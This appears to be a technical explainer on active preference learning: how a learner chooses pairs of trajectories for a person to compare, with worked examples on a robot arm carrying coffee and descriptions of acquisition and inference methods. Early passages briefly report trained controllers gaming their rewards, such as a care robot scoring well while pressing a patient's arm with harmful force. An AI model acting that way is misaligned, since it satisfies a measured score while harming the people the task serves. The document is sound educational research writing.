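# Active preference learning: choosing which pairs of trajectories to show a human, and what it costs in high-dimensional behaviour spaces

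## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why the choice of comparisons matters

Active preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what a person wants a system, such as a robot arm or a chatbot, to do. A program called the learner shows the person two examples of behaviour and asks which is better. Each answer narrows down the person's goals a little, and the learner uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. This choice makes the method "active"; a passive version would show pairs at random or use whatever pairs were available.

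The method grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone has to specify what earns reward, which is hard.

### Why people compare behaviours instead of writing rewards

A reward function gives each behaviour a number for how good a person considers it. An engineer can try to write one directly, which in practice means guessing a formula, training the system, and changing the formula when the result is unsatisfactory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked other groups how they had designed their rewards for self-driving systems, and all eight that described their process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the system drove satisfactorily. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses Hungry-Thirsty, a small test world whose reward is a weighted sum of a few variables, because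 practitioners struggle to design rewards even there.

Language models can now write reward functions, often better than people do, but a high score still doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, includes a simulated care robot that scratches a patient's itch. One trained robot scored well on the task's standard reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. On simulated humanoids, nine of 67 trained controllers earned over 75% of the available reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper, though few people would be likely to find the care robot's behaviour acceptable.

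The other obvious approach is demonstration, where the person performs the task and the learner infers the goal. But a robot arm with many joints is awkward to steer by hand, and some bodies are too unlike ours to steer at all. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also point out that someone teaching a robot can attend to only so much at once, so the demonstrations cover some aspects of the task well and others badly. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person teaching to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback.

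A comparison requires only that sort of recognition, and it's also easier than giving marks out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores, especially on simulated robot movement.

In the same experiments, each comparison took a person three to five seconds on average, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For the Atari games, about 5,000 answers cost roughly $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Labour was therefore the larger expense, even at low wages and with quick questions. Someone setting up a robot at home would presumably give up long before 5,000 questions, so the learner has to make do with perhaps a few dozen.

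### A robot arm with a full cup of coffee

Merker and colleagues simulated a seven-jointed robot arm that has to carry a full coffee cup across a table, past an open laptop and a person. One complete movement of the arm is a trajectory, a sequence of states (where the joints are) and actions (how they move). Each simulated trajectory has 21 waypoints.

The learner describes a trajectory by its features, which are measured properties of the movement. Three will do here: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, and tilt of the cup. The reward weights, written w, are numbers that determine how much each feature counts. The usual assumption in this field is that the reward is a weighted sum:

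R(trajectory) = w · features = w₁ × (laptop distance) + w₂ × (person distance) + w₃ × (tilt)

The learner doesn't know the person's true weights. Its reward model is its estimate of the reward function, which here consists of three estimated weights. The linear form keeps the calculations tractable, but it can only express preferences about the features it includes. If the person also cares about noise, no setting of these three weights will capture that.

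Here is an invented case, with each feature averaged over the movement and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Laptop distance | Person distance | Tilt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | |
| Trajectory A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Trajectory B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Trajectory A passes close to the person but holds the cup nearly level. Trajectory B gives the person plenty of room but swings over the laptop and tips the cup. With these weights, A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's.

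### From rewards to answers

People don't always pick the trajectory with the higher reward, particularly when two are close. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

The parameter β sets how consistently the person prefers the trajectory with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the answers become almost deterministic. In the coffee example the reward gap is 0.2, so with β = 5 the exponent is −1 and the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. With β = 1 it falls to 55%, and with β = 20 it rises to 98%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

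The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal the shift, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Doubling every weight and halving β also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a learner needs a convention for the size of w. Merker and colleagues cap its length at one.

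The model also implies that the chance of a mistake falls to zero as the reward gap grows, but a tired or distracted person will sometimes press the wrong button on even the easiest question. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random.

### The query loop

With a model of how people answer, the procedure is short.

1. Start from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any answers. For the coffee arm it assigns a probability to every combination of three weights.
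2. Choose a pair of trajectories and ask which is better. This is a preference query.
3. Record the answer and update the distribution by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior.
4. Treat the posterior as the new prior and go back to step 2, until the query budget runs out or more answers would make no difference.
5. Find the trajectory, or train the controller, that does best under the learned reward.

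Bayes' rule in step 3 multiplies the prior probability of each candidate w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that everything adds up to one:

posterior(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × prior(w)

Suppose the learner is considering two candidate sets of weights, each with a prior probability of 50%. One is the set in the table. The other, (0.2, 0.9, −0.2), describes someone who cares mostly about the robot keeping its distance from people. Under the second set, B scores 0.25 higher than A, and with β = 5 the chance of preferring A is only 22%. If the person picks A, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.22), or about 77%. If the person picks B, it drops to about 26%. A real learner updates a continuous range of weights in the same way, but has to approximate the calculation.

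The steps don't have to run in order. In deep reinforcement learning, where the reward model is a neural network, the system's behaviour changes as it learns to act, so humans need to keep comparing new trajectories. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, their program for the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, and played the same rally over and over.

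### At most one bit per answer

A question with two possible answers gives at most one bit of information on average, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It gives the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person answers without error. Ten perfect answers can therefore single out one of at most 1,024 reward functions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference-based learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many variables from yes-or-no answers. A reward function with more unknown weights generally takes more questions to learn.

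Most questions provide much less than one bit of information. In the two-candidate example, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty and has, on average, about 0.8 bits left after the question about A and B, so the question provides about 0.2 bits. If the pair instead differed only in laptop distance, by 0.5, the person would choose the trajectory farther from the laptop with probability 73% under one candidate and 62% under the other, so the answer would do little to distinguish them. That question provides about 0.01 bits, a twentieth as much, and takes just as long to answer.

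Active selection scores each candidate query with an acquisition function and asks the highest-scoring one. Random querying picks pairs without scoring them and is the baseline that any active method has to beat.

Active selection can require far fewer queries than random selection, and its advantage seems to depend on how rare useful queries are. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) compared the two in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, using a simulated expert on four standard control problems. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 selected queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. The random pairs often showed two nearly identical movements, and later pairs tended to repeat earlier ones. Active selection was only slightly better on two other problems. For a swinging two-link robot, about 25 random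 queries were enough. In a bicycle-balancing task, most random pairs were useful because good riding was easy to tell from bad.

The simpler way to supply the learner with pairs is a query pool, a fixed set of candidate pairs prepared in advance. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for these methods, builds its pairs from a predefined set of trajectories. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories for the coffee task and drew their queries from 60% of them, enough for about 450 million pairs.

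Query synthesis instead constructs a new pair by optimisation. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, requiring both trajectories to be ones the car could physically follow. Synthesis takes more computation per question, but it can produce comparisons that a fixed pool doesn't contain. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed trajectory sets for this limitation in *CRED*, and their method generates new surroundings for the robot as well as new movements.

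### Where the method came from

Several groups brought preferences into reinforcement learning at about the same time. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) used label ranking, a technique for learning to put options in order, to rank the actions open to a system from most to least promising. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the ranking to build a better candidate. The motivation was swarm robotics, where an expert may recognise good collective behaviour without being able to say what each robot should do.

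*APRIL* (2012), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, added active selection. The program chose each new demonstration for its expected usefulness, and the expert, again simulated, only had to judge whether it improved on the best one so far. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer-treatment problem, it took about 15 judgements to match a method that learned from an expert demonstration. The same year, Wilson and colleagues replaced whole performances with short snippets from a common starting point, which are easier to judge, and kept a posterior over policies.

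Two papers from 2017 shaped later work. Sadigh and colleagues learned reward weights for driving from questions that their system synthesised, and tested the method on people. Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-made features with neural networks trained on comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but used less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short. With 700 answers per task, their system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics problems. It also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula, from 900 queries in under an hour.

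Both lines of work continue. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) lists several robotics uses of learned preferences, including simulated driving, help with assembly, navigation among people and touch feedback. Deep reinforcement learning still uses short clips because, according to *PAWS* (2026), people's preferences between long trajectories are hard to obtain reliably.

The best-known use is in training language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, often because this is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. The statistics are the same as for the coffee arm, including the Bradley-Terry formula and, in the basic version, the weighted sum of features. But the features come from inside the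 network, and there are far more than three. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

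## Scoring a candidate pair

The acquisition functions below all use p(w), the probability that a person with weights w would pick the first trajectory. The Bradley-Terry model gives this probability for each w that the learner still considers possible. The learner averages p(w) over its current distribution over w to get p̄, its predicted probability that the person will pick the first trajectory.

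### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues scored pairs by volume removal in their 2017 driving study. When Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of an answer, the total probability mass shrinks below 1 until the learner rescales it. The shrinkage is the volume removed. If the person picks the first trajectory, a mass of p̄ remains and 1 − p̄ is gone. If the person picks the second, p̄ is gone. Weighting these by how likely each answer is gives the expected volume removed:

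volume removal = p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

The score reaches its maximum of one half when p̄ = 0.5, so the learner picks the question whose answer it is least able to predict. If the person never made mistakes, every p(w) would be 0 or 1, and an even split would eliminate half the probability mass whichever answer they gave.

The 2017 study used continuous trajectories of a car on a road with other moving vehicles, and the learner had to search for the two trajectories that would remove the most volume. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, by Katz, Maleki and colleagues, reuses the driving problem. In a typical scene, a human-driven car moves from the right lane into the middle one, and a person chooses which of two trajectories the robot car should follow. Four hand-written features describe each trajectory: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the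 road and avoiding the other car.

Sadigh and colleagues represented the learner's beliefs about the weights w by a log-concave distribution. Its logarithm never curves upward, so it cannot have several separate peaks. Bradley-Terry answers preserve this shape because the logarithm of each answer's probability is also concave in w. The study also bounds the number of questions needed to converge, using a general argument about choosing one question at a time and measuring progress by the volume removed.

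In simulation, the method converged on the right reward faster than a learner that didn't choose its questions actively and one that didn't synthesise them. Katz and colleagues report that participants in the user study ended up with similar reward functions. The participants may have wanted much the same thing from a car, or the features may have been too coarse to show how their tastes differed. We can't tell which from the faster convergence, because a learner can converge quickly on the best weights for an inadequate set of features.

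A more basic problem is that volume removal gives a pair the same score whether the answer is hard to predict because the person's preferences are still unknown or because the person can hardly tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Volume removal leads the robot to ask for a comparison of 4.9 with 5.1. A perfect answer would halve the range, but nobody could give one reliably.

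The extreme case is a pair of identical trajectories. Their reward gap is zero under any weights, so p(w) = 0.5 for every w, and p̄ = 0.5. The score 2p̄(1 − p̄) then reaches its maximum of one half, even though the question is useless. Either answer halves the mass at every w, and rescaling restores the distribution the learner had before.

The same fact weakens the 2017 bound, which guarantees that volume is removed but not that anything is learned. Ten questions about identical trajectories reduce the mass before rescaling to 1/1,024 of its original value, yet the answers provide no new information.

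Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method still worked because the optimiser usually failed to find the highest-scoring pair. The search problem has many local peaks, and an optimiser stuck on one of them may return a more useful question than the global optimum.

### Information gain

The remedy they propose is to score a pair by information gain, the amount by which the learner expects its uncertainty about w to fall. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H and measured in bits:

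information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

E stands for an average, in this case over the possible answers. Computing the formula directly is awkward, because it requires the entropy of a distribution over a continuous space of weights, once before the question and once for each possible answer. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. The expected fall in entropy equals the average of log₂[posterior(w) / prior(w)] over weights and answers, and by Bayes' rule that ratio is the same as P(answer | w) / P(answer). Substituting gives

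information gain = E[log₂ P(answer | w)] − E[log₂ P(answer)] = h(p̄) − E[h(p(w))]

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The first term, h(p̄), is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. A pair scores high only if the learner can't predict the answer and the person can give it confidently.

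In practice the learner draws M sets of weights from its current distribution, calculates the answer probability pᵢ for each, and takes averages:

information gain ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ), with p̄ = (1/M) Σ pᵢ

Bıyık and colleagues write the same estimate as a single double sum over answers and samples:

(1/M) Σ_answers Σᵢ P(answer | wᵢ) log₂[M × P(answer | wᵢ) / Σⱼ P(answer | wⱼ)]

Volume removal needs the same M probabilities, so the amount of computation grows in the same way for both scores.

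If the two trajectories are identical, every pᵢ is 0.5, so both terms equal 1 bit and the information gain is zero. No pair can score lower, because h is concave and so the average of h(pᵢ) can't exceed h(p̄). Volume removal ranks this pair first, but under information gain it is tied for last.

### An example with four candidates

Suppose the coffee robot has narrowed the person's weights down to four equally likely vectors, w₁ to w₄, and has four pairs to choose from. The middle columns give the probability that the person picks the first trajectory of each pair.

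| Pair | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | p̄ | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Pair A might show two nearly identical movements. Neither the learner nor the person could predict the person's answer, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For pair B, the learner is just as unsure, but under each possible true vector the person would give one of the two answers with 95% probability. Since h(0.95) is 0.29, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Volume removal uses only p̄, so it gives both pairs the same score.

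Pair C could be a careful movement against one that tips coffee over the laptop. Anyone could answer it easily, but the learner can already predict the answer. Pair D distinguishes w₁ from the other three. If the person chooses the first trajectory, the probability of w₁ rises from 25% to 86%, but this happens only 27.5% of the time. The more common answer makes w₁ unlikely but leaves the other three tied, so D is less informative than B on average.

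The learner begins with four equally likely vectors, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. After one answer to B, the two vectors that the answer favours have a probability of 47.5% each, and the other two have 2.5% each. The entropy is now 1.29 bits, which confirms the gain of 0.71 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching among obstacles. They generated 100 random reward functions, simulated a person for each, and let the learner choose from 500,000 random queries. Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. However, the simulated people answered according to the same kind of probability model that the learner used, the most favourable setting for a score that relies on predicting how unsure a person will be. Results from a smaller study with real participants also favoured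 information gain.

Information gain has become a common choice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adopts the 2019 version, and *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses information gain to personalise vibration feedback. The vibration paper replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. For an assumed level of answer noise, a pair's score then depends only on the mean and variance of the reward gap between the two options. If the variance is zero, there is no uncertainty about the gap left to reduce, so the score is zero even if the person is unsure which option they prefer.

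An informative question can still be a strange one. Katz and colleagues show a pair chosen by information gain in which one car repeatedly crashes into another and the alternative drives off the road and then backwards. The answer would reveal how the person weighs collisions against leaving the road, but no sensible car would do either. They prefer a disagreement score, which chooses two weight vectors, wᵢ and wⱼ, that maximise

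p(wᵢ)p(wⱼ) + μ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here p(wᵢ) is the plausibility the learner assigns to wᵢ, and μ sets how much the distance between the two vectors matters. The person then sees the best trajectory for each vector, so each option is reasonable under some set of preferences. Ensemble disagreement applies a related idea to neural reward models by looking for pairs on which separately trained models predict different answers. The APReL library by Bıyık and colleagues also includes two scores, regret and Thompson sampling, meant to find good behaviour quickly instead of learning every weight.

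### Maximising the determinant of the Fisher information

One of the criteria statisticians have long used to choose informative experiments fits the Bradley-Terry model well. Let x be the first trajectory's features minus the second's. The reward gap is then w · x, and Liu and colleagues point out that learning the weights w becomes an ordinary logistic regression on these differences.

The Fisher information measures how sharply an answer distinguishes the true weights from nearby ones. Mathematically, it is the expected curvature of the answer's log-probability as w changes. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it for a set of comparisons as

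F = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ

where xxᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of x. Their formula absorbs the consistency parameter β into the weights. Keeping it separate multiplies each term by β², which has an unpleasant consequence for anyone who works with tired people. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same factor for the information one answer provides about the reward gap. Halving β therefore leaves only a quarter of the information when the answer probability is the same.

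Each term is the product of p(1 − p) and the matrix xxᵀ. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer, which is highest when p = 0.5. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided question, where p is close to 0 or 1, to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which would reveal little about either player. The matrix xxᵀ grows with the difference between the trajectories and encodes its direction.

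With enough answers, the inverse of F approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The region of plausible weights is then roughly an ellipsoid, which gets smaller as the determinant of F grows. D-optimal design chooses pairs to maximise this determinant. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contrasts it with A-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the estimates. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes E-optimal design, which focuses on the direction in which the data determine the weights least precisely.

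For a learner that picks one pair at a time, the criterion simplifies. Adding a pair to the existing information F multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) xᵀF⁻¹x

and xᵀF⁻¹x is the learner's present variance about the reward gap. Like information gain, this score is high only when the learner is unsure of the gap, so it doesn't reward identical trajectories, for which x = 0.

The coffee pair in the first section had x = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5): the first trajectory kept farther from the laptop, came closer to the person and tilted the cup less. Suppose the learner starts with independent weights, each with a variance of one, and estimates them as (0.4, 0.6, −0.6), with β = 5. Then p = 0.73, and the question multiplies the determinant by about 4.7. Asking it again would multiply the determinant by only 1.8. A better second question would compare a trajectory that stays farther from the laptop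 with one that holds the cup more level. This pair has x = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and would multiply the determinant by 3.9. The first question gave no information about this trade-off, because the two feature differences are at right angles to each other.

The starting variance matters because a single comparison gives information about only one direction in the space of weights. With three weights and fewer than three comparisons, the determinant of F alone is therefore zero. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that avoids this by adding the information in the prior. They also test a version that includes the information from earlier answers.

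The entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on the logarithm of the determinant, which connects the criterion to information gain. The expected fall in entropy is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor above. Treating the four candidate vectors as a Gaussian with the same mean and spread gives 0, 0.83, 0 and 0.50 bits for pairs A to D. The ranking is the same as before, and the numbers are fairly close. But the formula gives 1.1 bits for the first coffee question, and a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit. The approximation is poor when the learner has few answers, and a home user may never get far beyond that stage.

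The formula is also circular, because p depends on the true weights, which the learner is trying to find. The learner usually substitutes its current estimate, so a bad estimate can lead to badly chosen questions. Some methods drop p(1 − p) and use only the feature differences. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* favours an unweighted matrix of this sort because it doesn't depend on estimated parameters, while *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that such designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal. Both are right, and the choice presumably depends on how reliable the early estimates are.

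If x is fixed, the factor p(1 − p) favours questions on which the person is torn. But when the learner can make the two trajectories more different along the same direction, xxᵀ grows with the square of the difference, and at first this outweighs the fall in p(1 − p). With a single unknown weight, the information peaks at a reward gap (multiplied by β) of about 2.4, where the person picks the better trajectory 92% of the time, so the best question may be a rather easy one. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses a different method to find such questions. It treats ambiguous comparisons as unreliable and constructs pairs that are informative and that people can also answer with confidence.

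The determinant is attractive for language models because it requires only a matrix calculation on the features from the network's last layer. Shen and colleagues compared eight scores on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rivals included:

- entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5
- maximum difference, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap
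- BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch of questions.

Two experimental-design scores performed best and were stable across settings. In the four-vector example, entropy sampling would score A and B equally, as volume removal does, and maximum difference would choose C. That choice is more reasonable than it looks, because maximum difference is partly meant to find excellent responses, and comparing the predicted best with the predicted worst checks whether the model has identified them.

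### One question at a time

All these scores measure only the value of the next question. Choosing pairs this way is called greedy selection, and it can miss a slightly worse question that would lead to a much better one later.

Planning further ahead quickly becomes impractical. A plan for ten questions must specify the first question, a second one for each answer to the first, and so on, which comes to 1,023 questions. In the coffee task, each of those could be any of 450 million pairs. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best adaptive sequence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Greedy selection only has to score the pool ten times, but even that may be too slow unless it scores just a sample of the pairs.

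A greedy learner can gain noticeably less information than one that plans ahead. Suppose the learner can ask two questions, chosen from pair B and two new pairs, E and F, with the same four weight vectors as before. A person with weights w₁ almost certainly picks the first trajectory of pair E, and anyone else almost certainly picks the second. Pair F has answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 for w₁ to w₄. Pair E has the highest information gain, at 0.81 bits, so a greedy learner asks it first, then B or F, for an expected total of 1.30 bits. A learner that planned ahead would start with B, then ask E if the answer pointed to w₁ or w₂ and F if it pointed to w₃ or w₄, for an expected total of 1.57 bits.

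Greedy selection can't do too much worse than optimal selection because information gain is submodular, meaning it has a form of diminishing returns. A question adds no more information to a list of questions than it would to a shorter list contained in it. Asking about pair B gives 0.71 bits the first time and only 0.17 the second, assuming the person's mistakes are independent.

Bıyık and colleagues use this property to derive a guarantee for information gain. Greedy selection gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence of questions if it is allowed ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With the same number of questions, the fraction is at least 63%. Guaranteeing 90% takes about 2.3 times as many, or about 23 questions when the best sequence has ten. Sadigh and colleagues had already derived a similar guarantee for volume removal, with the weakness described above.

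The result for information gain assumes a finite set of queries and no sampling error. Neither assumption quite holds for a learner that synthesises trajectories and estimates its scores from samples.

The proof also relies on a theorem about sets of questions chosen in advance, whereas the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the learner assigns 90% probability to one weight vector and 5% to each of two others. A question that reveals whether a particular one of the unlikely vectors is correct provides 0.29 bits of information on average. If an earlier answer rules out the most likely vector, the same question provides a full bit. Diminishing returns hold on average over the possible answers but can fail for a particular answer, so the proof doesn't directly cover a comparison with the best adaptive plan.

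Where the guarantee applies, it compares the greedy sequence of questions with the best possible sequence under the learner's own prior, features and answer model. If the features leave out something the person cares about, a near-optimal sequence may still lead to the wrong reward function. The guarantee also does not compare greedy selection with random querying or ensure that a few questions will be enough. If the best possible sequence needs 300 questions to pin down the weights, a nearly optimal greedy learner will need hundreds too.

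## Tracking uncertainty and producing candidate pairs

The worked examples in the previous section had four weight vectors and four pairs. A real learner works with a continuous range of weights, or a neural network, and may have hundreds of millions of pairs to choose from, so it has to approximate its uncertainty and limit its search for pairs.

### Sampling the reward weights

After a few answers, the posterior over the weights no longer has a simple formula. Bayes' rule gives its height at any single w, up to an unknown constant, but the scores need averages over the whole distribution. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm estimates those averages with a random walk:

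1. Start at any allowed w.
2. Propose a new point, w′, a random step away.
3. Divide the posterior at w′ by the posterior at w. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to w′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

The unknown constant cancels in step 3. After enough steps, the walk has spent time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so the recorded positions can serve as samples.

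Suppose the person with the coffee robot prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and the prior treats all weight vectors of length one or less equally. The walk is at (0.4, 0.6, −0.6), where the probability of that answer is 73%. A proposed move to (0.2, 0.9, −0.2), where the probability is 22%, is accepted 0.22 / 0.73, or about 30%, of the time, while the reverse move is always accepted.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) draws 1,000 samples this way, using a version that adapts its steps to where the walk has already been. To save time, it also replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, exp(β × reward gap)). The move above then succeeds 29% of the time, which is only a small change. But this formula no longer distinguishes weights that slightly favour the chosen trajectory from those that strongly favour it.

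Each answer changes the posterior, so the random walk that samples from it has to run again before the next question. That is manageable with three weights, but a small reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and a random walk would take far too long to explore that space.

### Gaussian processes for nonlinear rewards

A weighted sum makes every extra centimetre between the cup and the laptop worth the same amount. Most people presumably care a lot about the first 20 centimetres and hardly at all about the difference between 80 centimetres and a metre.

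A Gaussian process can represent such a preference without assuming a formula for it. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) apply one to a robot arm playing a form of mini-golf with eight targets, which each user may rank differently. To express every ranking, a weighted sum would need several features, such as the distance to each target, whereas the Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

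The process assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A function called the kernel sets how strongly two rewards are correlated, in this case mainly through

exp(−θ × squared distance between the features)

With θ = 2, the correlation between trajectories A and B is 0.22. If a third trajectory differs from A by 0.1 in each feature, its correlation with A is 0.94. If the human prefers A, the estimated reward of the third trajectory would therefore rise almost as much as A's own. The full kernel also fixes the reward of one arbitrary reference point at zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

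With yes-or-no answers, the posterior is not an exact Gaussian process. It is usually approximated with the Laplace method, which finds the most probable reward values and fits a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature as the posterior at that point. This gives the learner the mean and variance of the reward gap, which are used to compute the information-gain score. The matrices have two rows per answer, so 60 answers require only a 120 × 120 matrix. However, Bıyık and colleagues assume there are few features to keep the computation manageable, and someone still has to choose those features well.

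### Ensembles and dropout

A neural reward model can take the robot's states directly as input. The most common way to estimate its uncertainty is to train several networks on the same human answers, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. The networks tend to give similar predictions where the answers constrain the reward well and different ones elsewhere.

Ensemble disagreement turns this into a procedure for choosing questions:

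1. Train M networks on all the answers so far. Five is a common number.
2. For each candidate pair, have every network estimate the total reward of both trajectories.
3. Record which trajectory each network ranks higher, as a 1 or a 0.
4. Calculate the variance of these M labels.
5. Ask about the pair with the highest variance, add the answer to the data and retrain all the networks.

If k of the M networks favour the first trajectory, the variance is (k/M)(1 − k/M). Five networks can therefore produce only three scores: 0 if they all agree, 0.16 for a four-to-one split and 0.24 for three to two. In a pool of 150,000 pairs, many will tie for the highest score.

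The variance of the predicted labels also doesn't reflect how confident the predictions are. Suppose the networks give the first trajectory probabilities of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 for one pair, and 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 for another. Both are three-to-two splits with a score of 0.24. If the learner treats the networks as samples from the posterior and computes information gain, it gets about 0.001 bits for the first pair and 0.62 for the second. Using the variance of the probabilities instead would also distinguish the two pairs.

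Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Dropout avoids this by training a single network while switching off a random part of it at each step. Switching off different parts at prediction time then gives as many variants as needed, but researchers dispute how well these variants represent real uncertainty.

### PreferenceEKF: a Kalman filter for reward networks

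PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keeps a proper posterior for a neural network by letting the weights vary in only a few directions. Its premise is that networks have many more weights than they need, so good solutions lie in a much smaller subspace. If θ is the full list of weights,

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is a fixed starting network, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the matrix A translates z into changes to the full network. A Gaussian posterior over z needs a covariance matrix with 40,000 entries, while one over the full network would need at least 4,096², or about 17 million.

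To find the subspace, the learner trains the network on eight answered questions for 420 steps. It discards the first 20 steps and saves every second set of weights after that, which gives 200 snapshots. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the snapshots vary, and these become A. The last snapshot becomes θ*. Random directions also work without the eight initial answers, and they match or beat the trained ones when the subspace is large enough.

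The learner then updates its distribution over z with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track things they can't observe directly, such as a vehicle's exact position, from a series of noisy measurements. Here z is the hidden quantity and each answer is a measurement. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. For each answer y, equal to 1 if the person picked the first trajectory and 0 otherwise, the filter computes:

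- Σ ← Σ + U, which adds a little uncertainty so that the model can keep adapting
- p̂, the Bradley-Terry probability of picking the first trajectory when z = μ
- H = β p̂(1 − p̂) × (gradient of the reward gap with respect to z), which measures how sensitive p̂ is to z
- S = HΣHᵀ + V, the expected variance of the answer, where V is the assumed noise
- K = ΣHᵀ/S, the Kalman gain, which sets the size and direction of the correction
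- μ ← μ + K(y − p̂)
- Σ ← Σ − KSKᵀ

The filter is called "extended" because it approximates the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate. PreferenceEKF repeats this approximation five times per answer, each time around the updated estimate.

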